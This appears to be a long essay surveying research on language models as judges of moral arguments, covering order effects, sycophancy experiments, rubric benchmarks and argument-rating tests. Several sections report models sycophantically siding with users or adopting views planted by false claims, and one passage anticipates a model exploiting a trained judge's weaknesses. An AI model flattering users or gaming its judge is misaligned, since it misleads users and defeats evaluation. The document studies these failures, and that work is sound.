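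The test did find incoherence. When the researchers asked models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better step about 97% of the time on average. Yet a model that chose step 5 over step 4 sometimes chose step 5 less often than step 4 against the same alternative. In the clearest cases, a model prefers step 4 to the park, the park to step 5, and step 5 to step 4, which is the kind of circle that the money pump exploits. Many of the dips must have been small, however, since smooth curves without reversals fitted the win rates closely.

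Only some of the 100 ladders concern moral questions. The largest groups are about American politics (29), personal finances (15) and human well-being (11). A ladder for population ethics would be easy to write. It could keep A at 100 people with a well-being of 10 and raise the well-being of the 200 people in B from 4 to 9, one point at a time. According to nearly every moral theory, each step makes B better. A model that preferred B to A at 7 but A to B at 8 would have made a mistake, whether or not claim 4 is true.

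### Philosophers in different orders

Professional philosophers don't pass such tests either. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair was the trolley case and a variant in which saving the five requires pushing someone in front of the trolley. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two acts as equally good or bad. The philosophers' judgements depended on order about as much as everyone else's. Order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means.

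Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2015 that the effects were just as large among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment. Making participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. They also found that philosophers' choices depended on whether a policy's description emphasised the people who would be saved or those who would die.

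Instability therefore can't by itself disqualify models as judges unless it also disqualifies the experts. The studies don't show whether models or experts are more stable, because they used different cases and measures. They do suggest that models and people have partly different weaknesses. Philosophers, like models, are sensitive to order and emphasis, but people in the study by Cheung and colleagues didn't share the models' tendency to answer "no" to opposite questions.

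When a judge, human or AI, gives different answers to questions that have the same right answer, or gives answers that can't all be true, at least one answer is wrong. If a judge gives different verdicts on two equivalent versions of a question in 24% of cases, at least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 12% of all its verdicts are wrong. The inconsistency doesn't show which ones. A judge that never changes its verdict between versions could still have any error rate, because it can give the same wrong verdict on both.

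## Sycophancy in moral discussion

Rewording a question gives a model no reason to change its verdict, but a user who argues back may give it a good one. A model that changes its verdict during a discussion may therefore be doing what a fair judge would do. It may also be sycophantic, which means moving towards the user's view because the user holds it rather than because of a reason given for it.

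When a question has a known answer, researchers can often tell whether a model that changes its answer is correcting a mistake or giving in to the user, though a flip rate counts both the same way. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models to work out what a simple program would do to a pair of counters, and then had a scripted user disagree. When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, mostly because it redid the calculation in writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly changed its answers without any new working.

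Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a response sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user expresses a belief or preference, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response worse as reasoning, for example because the model stops questioning a doubtful premise. A model that changes its view because of new evidence doesn't meet the third condition. That condition is hard to apply to disputes between moral theories, because nobody can look up whether the model's new verdict is better than its old one, and two philosophers may disagree about whether an argument justified the shift.

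### Telling persuasion from capitulation

Researchers can get round this by comparing conversations that differ in only one respect. They first keep the argument the same and change whose view it is. Then they keep the speaker the same and change how good the argument is. If P is the share of conversations in which the model ends up agreeing with the view, the two differences are:

Speaker effect = P(strong argument, user's view) − P(strong argument, someone else's view)

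Argument effect = P(strong argument, user's view) − P(weak argument, user's view)

A model that responds only to reasons has a large argument effect and a speaker effect near zero, while a completely sycophantic model has the reverse.

As an invented example, suppose a user defends utilitarianism by arguing that B is better than A in Parfit's paradox. The strong argument adapts Huemer's version to Parfit's populations: A's hundred people rise from 10 to 11 while another hundred appear at 4, and then everyone moves to 8. The weak argument is that B is better because it contains more people, which would also make a large population in torment better than a small one. Two imaginary models respond as follows:

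| Share of conversations in which the model agrees that B is better | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| No argument, and nobody's view mentioned | 30% | 30% |
| Strong argument, user's view | 70% | 70% |
| Strong argument, a stranger's view | 68% | 40% |
| Weak argument, user's view | 35% | 68% |

Model M has a speaker effect of 70 − 68 = 2 points and an argument effect of 70 − 35 = 35 points, so it shifted because of the argument. Model N has a speaker effect of 30 points and an argument effect of 2, so it mostly deferred to the speaker. An experimenter who compared only the first two rows would see both models rise from 30% to 70% and conclude that they were equally sycophantic.

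Somebody still has to decide which argument is stronger, but this is easier than deciding whether B is better, especially if the experimenter chooses pairs with an obvious gap in quality. A speaker effect also isn't always a fault, since some speakers know more than others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy about facts as ordinary use of information from the conversation, except that the model gives the user's position too much weight. Models in that study adopted a source's answer more often when told the source was more accurate. The user and the stranger in the invented example should therefore have the same credentials.

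### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

Researchers can look for signs of sycophancy without an answer key by checking whether a model gives contradictory verdicts. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts in which the forum Am I the Asshole? had cleared the narrator of blame. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions, and could only answer that the narrator was or wasn't at fault. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 15%, and highest for Llama 3 8B, at 68%.

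If exactly one party is at fault, at least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong. But the models couldn't answer that nobody was at fault, so a judge who thought so would have had to clear both narrators. A model that ignored the stories and cleared 69% of narrators at random would also clear both narrators in about 48% of pairs, because 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48. The two versions of a story don't always contain the same facts, either. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), an audit of the test, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points.

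Cheng and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, which was to retell the stories in the third person. This comes close to measuring a speaker effect, because the user is no longer a party to the dispute. The score fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. If these models had cleared narrators mainly because they were the users, the scores should have fallen much further. The retold stories still gave one party's version of events, so some sycophancy towards that party may have remained. Even so, leniency and one-sided stories probably explain a good part of the 48%.

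In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test with 1,000 pairs on newer models. They compared the public chatbots with the interfaces that programmers use, which is where researchers run most tests. ChatGPT cleared both narrators 24.2 percentage points more often in the chatbot than through the programmers' interface. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, clearing both in 82.3% of pairs through the programmers' interface and 43.0% in the chatbot. Companies add their own instructions and features to chatbots, but the study couldn't identify which of these caused the differences. Published scores may therefore poorly predict how the same model responds to ordinary users.

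### Distance, ownership and numbers

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) examines when models give way and when they resist. Eight models used a seven-point scale to rate 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm to others. Each model then received its own answer back with an argument for a different position.

Models moved readily towards positions close to their own. When the argument recommended a position one or two points away, they typically closed 30 to 50% of the gap. When the position was four or more points away, they closed only 7 to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended position in 157 trials at these longer distances. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were, as rated by another model, explained little of this pattern.

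It can be reasonable for a model to resist views far from its own, because a single argument often justifies only a modest change. But this resistance makes the model hard to correct when its first answer is badly wrong. A model that initially strongly prefers A to B might resist Huemer's argument more than a neutral model would, even though the argument is just as good.

In a second experiment, Wang and Koch measured how much the supposed speaker mattered when no argument was given. They took a position the model had not chosen and presented it as the model's own earlier answer, the user's, or another AI's. The table shows, for three of the older models, the share of trials in which the model then favoured the planted position over its original one.

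| Model | Model's own earlier answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The same position gained 27 points with GPT-4o, 12 with DeepSeek and 39 with Qwen when it came from the user rather than from another AI. Positions presented as the model's own earlier answers influenced GPT-4o and DeepSeek even more. A user who falsely says "you told me earlier that B is better" could therefore plant a view without defending it. The other five models, most of them newer, were less susceptible, with a gap of 5 to 27 points between positions presented as their own and those presented as another AI's. When Wang and Koch then argued for the original answer, seven of the eight models kept the planted one in 26 to 47% of the trials in which they had adopted it.

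The third experiment put a model in a discussion with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 lost confidence roughly in proportion to the number of copies that disagreed with them. The five more capable models stayed confident when two copies disagreed and one agreed, and some became more confident than when all three agreed. When all three copies disagreed, the more capable models abandoned their first answer in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the other two. Each additional opponent brought another argument as well as more pressure, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

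### Whether morality is a special case

Wang and Koch conclude that the effect of distance is specific to moral judgement, because it mostly disappeared on factual questions. They tested this on only 17 questions and four of the models, and acknowledge that so few questions limit the claim. They also kept only factual questions on which the models already leaned clearly towards the right answer, but didn't select the dilemmas this way. A model that is already certain of an answer is unlikely to change it, however close the alternative is. Each factual question also had just two possible answers, so the middle of the scale didn't represent intermediate positions, as it did in the dilemmas. The difference could therefore come from the models' certainty or from the type of question.

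A fairer comparison would use factual questions about which the models are as unsure as they are about the dilemmas. Huang and Zhang come close to this by identifying the questions on which a model's own answers were split. On those questions, a user's opinion moved GPT-5 mini 61 points more in moral cases than in arithmetic, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 65 points more. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way to the user on almost all the arithmetic questions. So some models, but not all, are much easier to sway about morality than about arithmetic.

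A larger study, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026), found that nine older models often changed their moral verdicts when told, without any argument, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 32%). On moral questions, they moved towards the benchmark's answer and away from it equally often, in about 37% of cases. Kim and Flanigan infer that models can't tell good pressure from bad in ethics. However, before any pressure, the models had matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. If a model's judgements are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, pressure in either direction should work equally well.

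### What a flip rate hides

How often a model changes its moral judgement depends heavily on how the user pushes back, though researchers often summarise sycophancy in a single flip rate. In their moral test, Huang and Zhang gave eleven recent models 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. After the model answered, the user added one line of pushback, which either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without offering one, and asked again. In a control conversation, the user asked again without that line, so the researchers could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. The table shows how many percentage points each type of line added to the flip rate of four models.

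| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, a model's rank under stated opinions was almost unrelated to its rank under challenges, with an average correlation of −0.01. Sonnet 4.6 was among the firmest models under stated opinions but among the weakest under challenges, so either test alone would give a misleading picture of it.

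A flip rate also averages over easy and hard questions. Huang and Zhang asked each model about each story 21 times to see how settled its judgement was. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers varied than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Sonnet 5, the average effect was 25.5 points across all stories and 91.7 points on the ten where its judgement was least settled. Disputes between moral theories are probably similar to those ten stories in how unsettled a model's judgement is.

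A model's stated reasons did little to keep the user's opinion from swaying its verdict. When the researchers included the model's rationale in its earlier answer, the user's opinion had only 3.1 points less effect on average than when that answer contained only the verdict. Filler text of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument produced much of the same reduction.

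None of the pushback lines contained an argument. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its judgment in response to either of the lines in the table, which is the right response to a user who gives no reasons. But a model that also disregards good arguments would do the same, and only a test of the argument effect could distinguish the two.

### Where in training sycophancy appears

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like being told they are right and reward models for saying so. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in the data developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. In three collections of advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

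*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy appears during preference training. The study used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. These models first learned to predict text, then trained on example conversations, and then went through preference training. On three tests of sycophancy, their scores after the example conversations were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

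These results don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Other AI models wrote a sizable share of the example conversations, and they may have passed on sycophancy from their own preference training. The results may also not hold for much larger models. Philosophy was an exception in one of the three, Tülu 3. The preference stage made it more likely to agree with users' opinions, mainly because of philosophical questions, on which the example conversations had made little difference. Developers who want to prevent sycophancy in philosophical discussion therefore need to consider both stages.

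### Few tests concern ethical theories

Hardly any of this research tests disputes about ethical theory. Yang and colleagues came closest, using philosophical questions from an older test based on the PhilPapers Survey. In that test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. On the full test, which also covers politics and language research, the finished models sided with the user in 92 to 94% of answers, where 50% would be neutral. But the survey covers all of philosophy, so the score is weak evidence about ethics in particular.

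The test also doesn't include a version in which someone other than the user holds the same view, so it can't isolate the effect of the view being the user's own. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, warn that tests with invented biographies may confuse sycophancy with personalisation, which users often want. A model should consider whether a user is vegetarian when recommending restaurants, but it shouldn't give a utilitarian and a Kantian different answers about which theory of the good is true.

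Models may sometimes confuse what is morally right with what the user believes or wants. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives examples of written reasoning in which models treated a user's opinion as authoritative on a moral question, or took their task to be satisfying the user's wishes. GPT-5.2 sometimes focused on the word "preference" in the instructions and treated a choice about whom to help as a matter of taste. Asking which theory has the better arguments, rather than which one the model prefers, might reduce this problem.

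Until better tests exist, users can run a small test themselves. A utilitarian could open several new conversations, present the argument for B as their own in half of them and as an opponent's in the rest, and compare the verdicts. Switching off any memory feature first would keep out earlier conversations, which may reveal which side they are on.

### When each side asks its own chatbot

Suppose a utilitarian and a critical-level theorist disagree about whether B is better than A, and each asks the same model in a separate conversation. Without sycophancy, the model would side with the utilitarian 60% of the time, whoever asked, so the chance that both users are told they are right would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. Now suppose sycophancy makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to favour the user's side. It would then agree with the utilitarian 80% of the time and with the critical-level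 theorist 60% of the time, so the chance that both are told they are right would double to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

When a model agrees with both parties to a dispute, each seems to have independent support, and the dispute may become harder to resolve. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people become less willing to take responsibility or apologise after a model has validated their actions. That evidence concerns personal conduct, but similar validation could make philosophers less willing to look for mistakes in their own arguments.

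The two could instead agree on one description of the problem, leave out who holds which view, and give it to the model together. This is easier for them than for a quarrelling couple, because Parfit stipulated the facts and neither side can leave out an awkward one. Each could also ask for the strongest case against their own position, which a sycophantic model may not give unless asked.

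## How well models assess moral arguments

Asking a model for the strongest case against one's own position helps only if the model can tell a strong objection from a weak one. This skill is easier to test than the truth of a verdict, because experts who disagree about a conclusion often agree about how strong the arguments for it are. In tests so far, models have been good at listing the considerations that bear on a moral dilemma but less good at judging whether a particular objection succeeds, and several overrated weak objections.

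### Marking an analysis against an expert's rubric

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics, or written lists of criteria, to score analyses of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others an AI has to decide for itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight between −3 (critically detrimental) and +3 (critically important). An analysis scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one.

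The rubrics are meant to leave the verdict open. To check this, one group of experts wrote careful analyses of 30 dilemmas, and another group wrote equally careful analyses defending the opposite conclusions. The first group's analyses averaged 53 points and the second's 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the rubrics clearly don't require one answer.

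Fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then analysed half the dilemmas. The table gives the average share of criteria the models satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |
| Helping the person to act | 50.1% |
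| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |

Models were therefore much better at avoiding harm than at weighing one consideration against another, which is what disputes in moral philosophy mostly require. However, Chiu and colleagues took these figures from the reasoning that models write before they answer, not from the answers. They had to use summaries for models such as GPT-5, whose full reasoning isn't public. Claude Opus 4.1 did badly on one dilemma because its reasoning contained only a plan to give a balanced analysis, but its answer could still have been good.

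Chiu and colleagues also tested whether models could reason within a given theory. They used 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, with rubrics that assumed the theory was true. Models averaged 65.9% on Kant's deontology, 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to. Scores on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, ranged from 41.3% to 72%.

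Chiu and colleagues interpret the differences as partiality towards deontology and utilitarianism. But each theory had its own scenarios and rubrics, so the rubrics for virtue ethics may have been harder to satisfy. A model can also apply a theory well without favouring it. For example, it could correctly explain why a utilitarian ranks B above A in Parfit's paradox and still rate A as better.

### Knowing the considerations and using them

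Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that most of the apparent weakness comes from the test. They had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done. GPT-oss-120b, the model that served as automatic judge in the original test, then checked whether the point of each expert criterion appeared somewhere in the model's rubric. For five of the models, the table compares these results with the scores for their ordinary analyses of the same 100 dilemmas.

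| Model | Experts' points found in the model's rubric | Score for the model's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

The two columns measure different things. A rubric writer tries to list everything a good answer might contain, while someone answering the question selects some considerations and argues from them. Leaving out a minor point lowers an analysis's score but may make it a better essay. The figures for analyses may therefore underestimate what models know.

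Rubric scores can overestimate how well models reason. Suppose an expert's criterion is that a good answer weighs a patient's wishes against the family's distress. A model's rubric covers this criterion just by listing it, whereas an analysis has to actually weigh the two. Opus 4.6's score of 89% shows that it can identify what belongs in a good analysis, but Zhu and Lazar accept that organising this material into a coherent argument is a separate ability.

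The results for small models are a reason for caution. Llama 3.2 3B, tiny by current standards, came within three points of Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task. The close scores could also mean that the judge accepted loose matches, since a generic remark about considering everyone affected could resemble many criteria. Comparing the experts' criteria with a model's rubric for an unrelated dilemma would show how much of the score comes from such remarks.

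Zhu and Lazar also criticized the experts' rubrics. Experts were supposed to include only what most good answers would contain, but GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the criteria too specific. Some combined several requirements, so an analysis could make the main point and still get no credit. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The scores on the reworded rubrics make it doubtful that the original scores showed poor reasoning. They don't show that the models reason well, though, because the reworded rubrics cover only what most good answers contain, which makes them easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The two were also less than a point apart on the original rubrics. It seems unlikely that they are about equally good at moral reasoning, so counting the points an analysis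 covers probably misses much of what distinguishes a good one.

The models' rubrics contained 5,748 points missing from the experts' rubrics, 2.26 times the number that only the experts made. Most of these extra points weren't about morality in a narrow sense. Of them, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or presentation, such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion, and 829 concerned admitting uncertainty. On consequences, duties and roles combined, models and experts added nearly equal numbers of points (1,448 and 1,330). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

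They also say that a score of about 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do at the same task. The original study allows a rough comparison: the careful analyses that experts wrote for both sides of 30 dilemmas averaged only 53 and 55 points. Those analyses were about 500 words long, and longer ones have more room to meet the criteria. The published formula also doesn't quite match the scale that the study describes. Still, missing points that experts also miss is weak evidence that models are bad at moral reasoning.

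### Dilemmas with irrelevant detail

Written moral dilemmas usually include few morally irrelevant details, so they barely test whether a model can pick out the relevant ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning what matters*, compared six models with philosophers and non-experts. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard dilemmas, but several did significantly worse when the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

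A later, larger test did not find that irrelevant detail hurt models in this way. The trivial edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva made to forum posts also had little effect. But some kinds of detail may matter more than others. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. These studies measured different things, and a model can notice every relevant fact and still let a sad but irrelevant one affect its verdict.

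This weakness should matter less in disputes between moral theories, because philosophers deliberately leave irrelevant detail out of their examples. Parfit, for example, describes his populations only by their size and level of well-being. The difficulty in these disputes is judging the arguments.

### How LMCA works

The most direct test of how well models assess moral arguments is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which covers arguments in philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, which is based on the idea that people can assess an objection without settling the dispute.

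Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob replies that it gives counterintuitive answers in trolley cases. His objection is central to the theory, but it depends on intuitions that Alice may not share. If Bob instead replies that utilitarianism breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite, his objection is harder to refute but less central, and it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said that she is discussing only finite cases. Similarly, the objection that "not worse than" isn't transitive is a serious problem for one version of the mere addition paradox, but it doesn't work against an author who has assumed that all populations are fully comparable.

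The test works in five steps:

1. The researchers collect short texts that defend a position. The current version has 560, from books, blogs, coursework and other sources.
2. They add objections to each text, 1,461 in total. People wrote some of them and models wrote others.
3. An expert rates each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales. These include how central the point under attack is to the position, how successfully the objection attacks it, how much of what it says is correct, and how clear it is. The last scale is an overall rating.
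4. A model rates the same objections using the same rubric.
5. The researchers calculate the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, and multiply it by 100.

One of the texts presents an argument intended to derive an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume famously doubted anyone could do. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to the text, both premises merely describe facts.

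One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything could still accept the premise. Another objection is that the "ought" is in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. If they are, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

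Claude Opus 4 gave a bad objection a score of 0.9 and praised it for spotting a hidden "ought". The objection sounds like the right kind of reply, but it points to the wrong premise. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical mistake, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. A judge used to find the faulty premise in a moral argument needs to notice whether an objection targets the right premise, not only whether it sounds right.

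### What the scores mean

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD, the test of consistent probabilities, and a set of questions on decision theory make up 20% each. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, where random guessing scores 0. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

Experts' ratings on LMCA are partly noise, so even a perfect judge would not score 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85, a correlation of 0.85. A model could in principle get about 100 on the other two tests, so the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Opus 5 was about 17 points below that. The best LMCA scores were also well below the estimated ceiling of 85, which Cooper and colleagues loosely predicted models would begin to reach in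 about a year.

A correlation shows whether a model gives higher ratings to the objections that experts rate higher, but not whether the model is too lenient. Suppose experts rate three objections 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, because equal steps in one set of ratings correspond to equal steps in the other. But the model has given 0.6 to an objection that the experts consider almost worthless. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the published LMCA score is a correlation of this type. It is therefore relevant to how well a model ranks several objections, but it isn't enough to show whether the model can judge if a single objection succeeds.

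### One main rater

One expert, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The full set has 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 objections have more than one rating, and more than half have only one. For objections with only one rating, a model's score measures how closely it agrees with a single researcher.

A smaller test suggests that other experts would often agree with her. For the early version, four researchers independently rated the same 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. After the raters discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, no two of them differed by more than 0.3 on nearly all the objections where they had disagreed widely. They came to agree closely about an objection's strength even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which is good evidence that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion.

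GPT-5, the best model at the time, was further from the group's final average than any of the researchers had been before the discussion. This comparison favours the researchers, because their own ratings went into that average. They were also colleagues with similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

Three large disagreements remained. In the first, the raters read a text differently and found each other's readings implausible. In the second, they disagreed about how compelling an imagined case was. In the third, they disagreed about whether the original author had already allowed for the objection. More discussion might resolve the first and third, but the second is the familiar problem of conflicting intuitions, which an objection to claim 1 of Parfit's paradox would also raise immediately.

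Another of the texts shows how a moral theory can affect a rating. Its author argues that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The objection relies on a person-affecting view, roughly the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Without the selection, the deaf child would never have existed, so nobody is worse off. Many people find this view intuitive, which makes the objection look strong, but philosophers have found serious problems with it, and a rater who takes them into account will give a lower rating. The researchers tried to balance these considerations but didn't always agree on how to do so. A model trained to match their ratings could learn their opinion of person-affecting views along with their standards for judging arguments.

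### Accepting bad counterexamples

Philosophers test definitions and moral principles by looking for counterexamples, such as the torture case against average utilitarianism. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether models can find such cases and recognise good ones. The test began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a definition, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

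The first definition of lying was saying something that you don't believe is true. An actor does this on stage without lying, so the definition needs another condition. Many of the models' counterexamples were less convincing. One definition of a neighbour required living close by, and a model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbours could live two miles away. All the judges rejected this objection because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

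Both authors and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5, and so did Opus 4.5 itself. On average, the people accepted 32% and Opus accepted 60%. Five people judging 60 items gives 300 comparisons with Opus, and the published figures imply that they divide like this:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

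When Opus rejected a counterexample, an individual expert agreed 90% of the time (108 of 120). When it accepted one, the expert disagreed 53% of the time (96 of 180). Its rejections were therefore much more reliable than its acceptances. It also rarely rejected a counterexample that an expert thought was good.

Opus may have been this generous partly because it was judging its own work, and a test with counterexamples by other writers would show how much that mattered. The experts also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same judgement on 57 to 78% of the items, and Opus agreed with the expert majority on 68%. In one counterexample, a model described a children's make-believe game without fixed rules. Four of the five experts denied that it was a game, while Opus accepted the counterexample and appealed to the views of psychologists and game theorists.

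The counterexamples also got worse in later rounds. In a version with three different models and 50 rounds, Opus accepted 48% of the first counterexamples but 9% of the last. Since Opus is lenient, experts would probably have accepted fewer. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, though its rated accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The models had to object in every round, whether or not anything was wrong, and then revise the definition to answer the objection. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot for one more objection to a moral principle may likewise end up with a long list of exceptions that don't improve the principle.

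### Teaching a model to judge objections

Training can correct some of this generosity. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred of the LMCA ratings and tested it on other objections. They measured how often it ranked two objections to the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes where the expert saw a large difference in quality. Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

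Training improved Qwen's ratings mainly by teaching it to recognise bad objections. One test set contained 100 objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen gave the 58 written by models an average of 0.72, and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. It gave the 42 written by people an average of 0.62, and rated only 10% of them 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of the 100 at 0.9 or higher.

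The untrained model may have been responding to fluent, confident prose. Another possible explanation is that LMCA deliberately includes some weak objections that had fooled other models, which makes it unusually hard for AI judges. The trained model might have learned only to distrust a certain style, but the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the objections. The improvement was less reliable for objections in Mandarin, but in a follow-up with longer training, the model did about as well in Mandarin as in English.

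That follow-up used only 262 objections for training, and the error rate on its test set fell by half. So few examples are unlikely to have taught a model philosophy from scratch. The researchers conclude that models can judge arguments better than they normally do, and that a little expert feedback can bring out this ability.

This is a small version of the first step on the escalating ladder, in which philosophers grade AIs' work and developers train on the grades. The next step would be to use the trained judge to improve a model that writes arguments. The researchers expect that model to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of arguing better. The judge would also pass on any mistakes in the ratings it learned from. A developer who wanted a fair judge of population ethics would need ratings from philosophers who disagree about claim 4.

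### Choosing between research proposals

Rating an objection is easier than many other judgements, because most of what matters is in the text. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a less well-defined task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

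The test, which does not involve moral philosophy, shows that skill at judging arguments may not carry over to other judgements that nobody can check. A judge has to weigh several merits and faults in each proposal. Choosing between claim 1 and claim 4 also requires this kind of weighing. A model might rate every objection to both claims correctly and still have no good way to decide which claim to give up.

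With only 92 pairs, a judge who flipped a coin would usually score between 40 and 60%, so even the best model's result is weak evidence of any skill.

The human benchmark has its own weaknesses. In a comment on *TASTE*, one reader doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers, who had years of experience, also agreed only 77% of the time, even after talking to each other and dropping the pairs they were unsure about. A model could therefore fall short of them partly because their preferences aren't a very precise standard.

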